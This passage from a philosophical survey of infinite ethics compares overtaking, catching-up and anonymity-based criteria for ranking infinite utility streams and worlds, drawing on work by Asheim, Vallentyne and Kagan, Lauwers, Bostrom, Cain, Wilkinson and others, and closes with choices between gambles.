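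One way to build the axiom into the criterion is to check the running difference only at the ends of blocks. Under fixed-step catching-up, one stream is at least as good as another if, for some block length k, the differences D_k, D_2k, D_3k and so on are all zero or more. For the alternating pair, these differences are all zero when k = 2. Kamaga and Kojima (2009) develop a version of overtaking with this kind of anonymity.

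This means giving up stationarity, the condition that putting the same first generation in front of two streams preserves their ranking. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, defend it as necessary for consistency over time. Without it, a planner who applies the same ranking every year could change her mind about two plans merely because a year has passed in which they were identical.

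Suppose that u and v are equally good, and that stationarity holds.

- Putting a 1 in front of both, (1, u) is as good as (1, v). But (1, v) is (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is u itself.
- By assumption, u is as good as v, and v is (0, u).
- So (1, u) is as good as (0, u). This contradicts strong Pareto, because the first generation is better off in (1, u) and everyone else is equally well off.

Preferring v also leads to a contradiction. If (0, u) were better than u, then by stationarity (0, 0, u) would be better than (0, u), and therefore better than u. But u is the same stream as (1, 0, u), which strong Pareto ranks above (0, 0, u). Anyone who accepts stationarity and strong Pareto must therefore hold either that u is better than v or that the two are incomparable. Limit-discounted utilitarianism and both versions of catching-up rank u above v, while strict overtaking treats them as incomparable.

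A supporter of fixed-step anonymity could give up stationarity instead, but the results are strange. Fixed-step catching-up ranks (0.1, u) above u, but putting another 0.1 in front of both streams reverses the ranking, so that (0.1, 0.1, u) is worse than (0.1, u). Delaying u by one period in return for 0.1 is therefore an improvement if the delay happens now, but a loss if it happens one period later.

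The trouble arises because the blocks must start at a particular date. Swapping dates 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns u into v. If swapping dates 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on were also harmless, v would be as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is u with the first generation's 1 replaced by 0. Fixed-step anonymity therefore has to allow the first set of swaps and forbid the second, although nothing about the generations themselves explains the difference.

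Nor does the axiom put an end to reversals. Asheim and colleagues compare (3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Overtaking ranks the first stream higher, and still does after the addition of fixed-step anonymity. Now rearrange both streams in the same way: move the second generation's utilities to date 1, those of every later even-numbered generation two dates earlier, and those of every odd-numbered generation two dates later. The streams become

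(0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, 0, ...)

(1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

The running difference is now −1, −2, −1/2, −3/2, −1/2 and so on, so the second stream overtakes the first.

### Rankings that no reordering can reverse

This last reversal applies the same rearrangement to both streams, so each generation keeps its utility under each plan and only its date changes. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on full anonymity, which is about comparing a stream with its own rearrangement. The reversal that Lauwers and Vallentyne describe also rearranges both streams in the same way, since a stream of zeros is the same in any order.

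Asheim and colleagues call the condition that rearranging two streams in the same way must not change their ranking "strong relative anonymity". It is weaker than full anonymity and compatible with strong Pareto, so Van Liedekerke's impossibility is no reason to reject it. They argue that it is reasonable even for generations. The people within a generation have no natural order, and if generations count equally, the order of counting them shouldn't matter either. A defender of overtaking can answer that generations follow one another in time, whereas any numbering of people is arbitrary. But if no generation counts for more than another, it is hard to explain why their order should determine which plan is better.

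Stationarity left open whether u is better than v or the two are incomparable. Relative anonymity rules out u being better, so the alternating pair must be incomparable. Swapping each odd-numbered generation with the next one in both streams turns u into v and v into u, so if u were better than v, v would also have to be better than u.

In response, Asheim and colleagues propose time-invariant overtaking. In its utilitarian form, one stream is at least as good as another if its total utility is at least as high over some finite group of generations and over every larger finite group that includes them all. The added generations can come from any dates. The criterion satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity, stationarity and strong relative anonymity.

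It ranks more pairs than the Basu–Mitra relation does. One example is the pair (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...). In the first stream, the first generation is better off by 2, and the later generations are worse off by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These losses never add up to more than 1, so any finite group that includes the first generation has a higher total in the first stream. The Basu–Mitra relation can't rank the pair, because infinitely many generations are worse off in the first stream.

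Asheim and colleagues also prove that their criterion leaves two streams unranked exactly when one reordering of the generations, applied to both streams, would put the first ahead at every date and another would put the second ahead at every date.

There are many such pairs. The policy that benefits 999 of every 1,000 generations is no longer an improvement, although every version of the overtaking criterion approves it, because its gains and losses both add up to infinity. Whatever group the planner starts with, she can add enough of the losing generations to make the total negative. Asheim and colleagues show that no rule based on overtaking can add further strict preferences to theirs without violating strong relative anonymity. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), Goodman and Lederman address the same limit for lotteries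 over infinite distributions. They characterize a utilitarian ranking as the most complete one that satisfies strong Pareto, relative anonymity and three further axioms.

The new criterion also keeps a fault of strict overtaking. It ranks (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) above the same stream delayed by one period, despite their equal sums, because any finite number of later generations gain less in total from the delay than the first generation loses. For the same reason, it ranks x above y in Basu and Mitra's earlier example. Lauwers and Vallentyne treat such pairs as equally good. Asheim and colleagues reply that this gives up strict preferences, which may leave a planner with more plans to choose among, and that it's unclear how to extend the idea to theories that don't add up utilities.

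## Vallentyne and Kagan's version for people, times and places

Generations come one after another, so a planner can start with the first and add up their values in order. People have no such order, and time without a beginning has an order but no first date. Vallentyne and the philosopher Shelly Kagan adapted the overtaking criterion to these cases in 1997. They compare worlds instead of streams, with locations in place of generations. A location is whatever carries value, such as a person, a time or a region of space. Each world assigns a finite value to every location, and the principles below apply to worlds that share the same locations.

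### From the Basic Idea to growing regions

Under the Basic Idea, one world is better than another if it has the higher total over every finite set of locations. A single location is a finite set, so the better world must have more value at every location. The Basic Idea ranks (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...), but it can't rank (2, 2, 2, ...) against (1, 3, 1, 1, ...), which has more value at the second location.

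The first strengthening, SBI1, lets gains at some locations make up for losses at others. World w is better than v if any finite set of locations can be expanded to a larger finite set over which w's total exceeds v's by at least some fixed positive amount k, and still does however many further locations are added. This ranks (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 3, 1, 1, ...), because the first world's total is higher by at least 1 over any finite set of three or more locations.

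Asheim and colleagues' time-invariant overtaking has almost the same form, but it lacks the fixed amount k, so it ranks (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) above the same values delayed by one period. SBI1 does not rank the first stream higher, because its lead shrinks towards zero as the set grows and eventually falls below any fixed positive k.

Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, illustrates the limits of SBI1 with the daily well-being of an immortal person:

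(3, 2, 3, 2, ...)

(4, 0, 4, 0, ...)

The differences are −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on. Whatever days the set already contains, adding enough odd-numbered days puts the second world ahead, and adding enough even-numbered days puts the first ahead. SBI1 therefore can't rank the pair. Strict overtaking ranks the first world higher, because the running total of the differences is −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, ..., which is positive from the fourth day on.

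SBI2, the second strengthening, applies the same test to bounded regions, such as unbroken runs of days, so the odd days can no longer be picked out without the even ones. The first world has the higher total over every run of four or more days, so SBI2 ranks it higher. This holds even if the immortal has always existed and there is no first day from which to start a running total.

The drawback is that SBI2 requires locations to have what Vallentyne and Kagan call an "essential natural order". They suggest that times and regions of space have one and that people don't. Bostrom complains that Vallentyne and Kagan never define this order clearly, and says they actually need a measure of distance.

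Their third principle relies more on distance, because it requires regions to grow equally in all directions. Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing* describes a case where this matters. Babies lie evenly spaced along an endless line, one for each integer, and an agent can give 9 units to every positive-numbered baby or 1 unit to every baby. SBI2 doesn't rank the options, because a run of babies can stretch much further to the left than to the right. If the run must grow equally on both sides, the first option eventually has the higher total, though the second would if the positive-numbered babies got only 1.1 units each.

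### Adding gains and losses separately

Lauwers and Vallentyne found a simpler rule that gives the same strict rankings as SBI1. Under this rule, one subtracts v's value from w's at each location, then adds up the gains and the losses separately.

- If both totals are finite, w is better when the gains are larger, v is better when the losses are larger, and the worlds are equally good when the totals match.
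- If only the gains are infinite, w is better.
- If only the losses are infinite, v is better.
- If both are infinite, the rule gives no ranking.

The clause about matching totals goes beyond SBI1, and it can apply even when both worlds have infinite sums. For example, (0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, ...) is as good as (1, 1, 1, ...), because the first location loses 1 and the others gain 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

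The rule follows from Zero Independence, a mild Pareto principle, and the principle that finite sums decide the ranking where they exist. Suppose that one location loses 5 and every other location gains 1. A loss of 5 at one location is as bad as a loss of 1/2 at each of ten others, because the sums are equal. If those ten losses replace the loss of 5, the first location breaks even, ten locations gain 1/2 and all the rest gain 1. No location loses, so the change is an improvement.

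Lauwers and Vallentyne also prove that their rule is equivalent to requiring limit catching-up under every possible listing of the locations. If either the total gain or the total loss is finite, the order of addition makes no difference. If both are infinite, one can list enough losses to push the running difference below −1, then one gain, and repeat this forever. Another listing swaps the roles of gains and losses to push the difference above 1 repeatedly, so neither world is at least as good under every listing.

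Independence from order therefore leaves more pairs of streams unranked. The rule can't rank (3, 2, 3, 2, ...) against (4, 0, 4, 0, ...), or (1, 1, 1, ...) against (2, 0, 2, 0, ...). Limit catching-up ranks both pairs, although it ranks (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...) only because the 2s come first.

### Why some pairs may have to stay unranked

Lauwers and Vallentyne believe worlds with infinite gains and infinite losses really are incomparable when their locations have no natural order. Their argument uses restricted transfers, which move value from a location with a positive amount to one with a negative amount without pushing either past zero. For example, one can turn (−1, 3) into (0, 2). They propose that if one world is better than another, it should stay better after any number of these transfers, even infinitely many.

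The differences between (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) are (1, −1, 1, −1, ...). Let the first location give its unit to the fourth, the third to the sixth, the fifth to the eighth, and so on. Only the loss at the second location remains. But if the third location gives to the second, the fifth to the fourth, and so on, only the gain at the first location remains. If the original pattern were better than a world of zeros, the first series of transfers would make it worse than zeros, and if it were worse, the second series would make it better. (A tie fails too: a tiny improvement at one location would break it, and the first series would then leave a net loss.)

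In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman identify a flaw in the principle. Let world a give 2 to each member of an infinite group and −2 to each of infinitely many others, and let b give 1 and −2 to the same two groups. By strong Pareto, a is better than b. Restricted transfers can turn a into a world of zeros, which would then have to be better than b. But b has infinite gains and infinite losses relative to zeros, so Lauwers and Vallentyne's rule can't rank the two worlds. Lauwers and Vallentyne's proof works if the principle covers only comparisons with a world of zeros. Goodman and Lederman object that this repaired version merely restates the idea that gains must outweigh losses, so it has little independent force.

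A better argument, which Goodman and Lederman credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell, relies on relative anonymity, the principle that rearranging two worlds in the same way can't change their ranking. In world w, everyone in an infinite group A gets 1, and in world v, everyone in a separate infinite group B gets 1. Everyone else in each world gets 0.

- As with the alternating pair, a swap turns each world into the other, so neither can be better.
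- Suppose instead that they are equally good. Let w⁻ be w with one member of A reduced to 0. Strong Pareto ranks w above w⁻, so v must also be better than w⁻.
- The remaining members of A still match B one to one. Swapping them turns v into w⁻ and w⁻ into v, so w⁻ must also be better than v, which is a contradiction.

So the two worlds are incomparable, and anyone who wants to rank them must give up strong Pareto or relative anonymity.

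Goodman and Lederman also prove that, if 0 and 1 are the only values, the gains-and-losses rule makes every comparison made by any ranking that satisfies both axioms. With more values, but only finitely many different ones in each world, a direct comparison of worlds needs one further axiom. It requires that if w is at least as good as v, this remains true after averaging both, location by location, with the same third world. This is a utilitarian assumption that excludes some forms of concern for equality.

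The restriction to finitely many values matters. Suppose w gives 1 to each member of A and v gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... to the members of B. Gains and losses are then both infinite, yet a more complete ranking satisfies all three axioms and puts w ahead.

### Rooms, guests and the choice of locations

Bostrom objects that SBI2 attaches moral importance to where people are. His example is Hotel Hilbert, which has infinitely many rooms with one guest in each. Two possible patterns of well-being, by room number, are

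(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...)

(1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...)

SBI2 ranks the first pattern higher. But each contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so the guests could turn the second into the first by changing rooms. SBI2 would then rank the world as better, even though everyone would be exactly as happy as before. Bostrom thinks this conflicts with classical utilitarianism, though he allows that some theories could accept it as a minor concession. Such a theory could still give every person equal status and rank finite worlds by their sums.

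Bostrom suggests falling back on SBI1 to avoid the problem, but this doesn't help if the rooms are the locations. Rooms 2, 5, 8 and so on do better in the first pattern and none does worse, so SBI1 and even strong Pareto give the same verdict as SBI2. If the guests are the locations, nobody's well-being changes and the worlds are equally good. The objection is therefore about treating rooms, rather than guests, as what carries value, and doesn't depend on the order of the rooms.

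The same choice affects Hamkins and Montero's challenge to Pareto, in which training raises every member of an infinite soccer team by one level. Lauwers and Vallentyne agree that the team is no better if each player then takes the position of someone who was one level higher, because the talent at every position is unchanged. They disagree with Hamkins and Montero only if the talent at each position rises. The pattern of talent is still the same, but the positions before training can be paired with those after it either so that talent is equal in every pair or so that it is higher after training in every pair. In a finite team, the first kind of pairing rules out the second, so it is safe to infer equal value from an equal pattern only for finite teams.

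James Cain showed in *Infinite utility* (1995) that comparing actions person by person and time by time can give opposite results. He imagines infinitely many immortal people at fixed places, with finitely many in any finite volume. A sphere starts one foot across and grows by a foot a year. Under the first of two actions, everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy. The second action reverses this. Under the first, each person is happy for a finite time at most and then suffers for ever, so the second is better for every person. But at any moment only finitely many people are inside the sphere and infinitely many are outside, so the first action is better at every time. Vallentyne's 1993 rule, which added up utility by date, selects the first action.

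In Cain's second case, nobody is immortal and the population is finite at any one time. The population starts with one person and triples every month, and each person lives for eighty years and one month. Under the first option, everyone has one good month followed by eighty years of headache; under the second, everyone has one month of headache followed by eighty good years. If a good month counts as 1 and a month of headache as −1, each life is worth −959 under the first option and 959 under the second. Yet newcomers always outnumber everyone else by at least two to one, so the running total is higher under the first option at every date. Any ranking that applies Pareto to both people and times would therefore be inconsistent here.

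Cain suggests that a utilitarian first compare outcomes person by person, and use Vallentyne's rule only where that comparison is indecisive. For example, if the people around the growing sphere lived for only eighty years, infinitely many would have good lives and infinitely many would have bad ones under either action. Confining the suffering to the sphere then seems preferable.

Hayden Wilkinson instead takes positions in spacetime as the locations. Suppose we must let either every second person or every fifth person in an endless line die. Infinitely many people do better under each option, so strong Pareto over people and relative anonymity make the options incomparable. Wilkinson finds this unacceptable, since letting every second person die seems clearly worse, and he argues that realistic choices affecting the distant future have a similar structure. Under his expansionism, we draw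 a sphere around a point in spacetime, add up the differences in value between two worlds inside it, and let the radius grow. One world is better if, for every starting point, there is a radius beyond which the sum always favours it. Letting every fifth person die is therefore better, because the deaths are sparser along the line.

Someone who accepts this must also accept that it can be better to forgo a change that would benefit some people and harm nobody. This is a serious objection to a theory originally concerned with people's well-being. Expansionism also doesn't remove all the gaps. Small acts change who is born later, and if the resulting differences in value are effectively random, their total inside the expanding sphere keeps crossing zero. Wilkinson proposes accumulating the leads, so that the size and duration of each one count. This settles some regular swings but not random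 ones, because the accumulated lead of a random walk without drift also keeps changing sign forever.

Relativity theory creates a further difficulty, because observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Cain describes two endless series of events. Each event in the first is worth 1. In the second, the first event is worth −1/2 and every later one −1. For one observer, the events occur in simultaneous pairs, one from each series, and the running total is 1/2 after each pair. For another, the second series is one event ahead, and the total is −1/2 after each simultaneous pair. Whether it would be better to prevent both series therefore depends on the observer. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, treats the relativity of remoteness in time as about as severe a problem as infinite totals. Measuring distance by the spacetime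 interval, on which all observers agree, doesn't straightforwardly help because, as Meacham notes, the region within one unit of interval from a point is infinite.

### Worlds with two ends

Bostrom also objects that SBI2 still leaves pairs unranked that seem easy to rank. In one example, the locations form an endless sequence followed by a reversed one, so that there is a last location as well as a first:

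(2, 2, 2, 2, ..., ..., 1, 1, 1, 1)

(1, 1, 1, 1, ..., ..., 1, 2, 1, 1)

The first world is better by 1 at infinitely many locations and worse by 1 at only one. But a region that begins near the end can't expand to include the gains near the start without becoming infinite, so SBI2 gives no ranking. The gains-and-losses rule does rank the worlds, because the gains are infinite and the losses total 1. Someone who accepts both SBI1 and SBI2 can therefore rank this pair.

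A harder case compares two worlds. The first has 1 throughout the opening sequence and 0 throughout the reversed one, and the second has these values swapped. Neither principle ranks these worlds. Bostrom grants that defenders could treat their theory as an open-ended project and add a principle for each new case. But Askell's argument applies exactly to this pair, so any principle that ranked it would have to violate strong Pareto or treat one end of the sequence differently from the other.

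### Choosing between gambles

Bostrom's remaining objection is that even a complete ranking of worlds wouldn't determine what an agent should do under uncertainty. Suppose she can have the second-best of three worlds for certain, or an even chance of the best and the worst. She should choose the certain world if the best is only slightly better and the worst is far worse, but gamble if the best is far better and the worst only slightly worse, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

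Frank Arntzenius offered a solution in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (2014). As Meacham explains, it extends Vallentyne and Kagan's method from outcomes to acts. It compares the acts' expected totals within a finite region as that region expands uniformly. One act is better than another if, wherever the region starts, its expected total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. For example, one act might give infinitely many babies 2 units each for certain, while another gives each a one-third chance of 3 units and a two-thirds chance of 1, with a single draw deciding the result for all of them. The gamble gives each baby an expected 5/3 units, so the certain option is better.

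The method also answers a question that Bostrom used to show what a bare ranking lacks. One act guarantees

(1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, 7, 8, 13, ...)

while the other produces (4, 5, 6, 7, 8, ...) with probability p and (1, 1, 1, ...) otherwise. How high must p be for the second act to be better? On Arntzenius's method, only p = 1 is high enough. The expected value of the second act at location n is 1 + p(n + 2), whereas the first act guarantees at least n. For any p below 1, the expected loss at later locations grows without limit.

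Meacham prefers a version that ignores spatial order. It ranks one act above another only if the sum of the expected differences favours that act whatever order the terms are added in. This version can't rank giving 9 units to each positive-numbered baby against giving 1 unit to every baby, so ignoring order leaves more options unranked for gambles too.

In *Infinite aggregation and risk*, Wilkinson (2020) objects to taking expectations location by location. In his example, a new energy source benefits some people and then pollutes for ever. With probability 1/2 the benefit goes to the first location, with probability 1/4 to the next two, with probability 1/8 to the next four, and so on. Each beneficiary gains 2. Every group after the beneficiaries loses a total of 1, spread equally among its members. In every outcome the gains are finite and the losses infinite, so using the energy source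 is certain to make the world worse. Yet the expected net gain is 1 at the first location, 1/4 at each of the next two, 1/16 at each of the next four, and positive at every later location. Using the energy source therefore ranks as better when local expectations are compared.

Wilkinson acknowledges that some people may find it more plausible to improve everyone's prospects than to avoid a certain worsening. The conflict also arises only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. If there are finitely many and each is worse under the gains-and-losses rule, their weighted average is worse too.

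His alternative takes the expectation of total differences between worlds. Each outcome of the energy gamble is infinitely worse than leaving things alone, so the gamble is worse. Where totals don't settle the matter, he compares the differences as if they were worlds. For example, one option is an even chance of (3, 3, 3, ...) or (0, 0, 0, ...), and the other is (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) for certain. Winning improves on the certain world by (2, 3, 2, 3, ...), while losing falls short of it by only (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The possible gain is larger than the possible loss at every location, so the gamble is better. This partly answers Bostrom, because ranking differences between worlds gives some information about how much better one world is than another. But the method can compare gambles only when the underlying criterion can rank the relevant worlds and differences.
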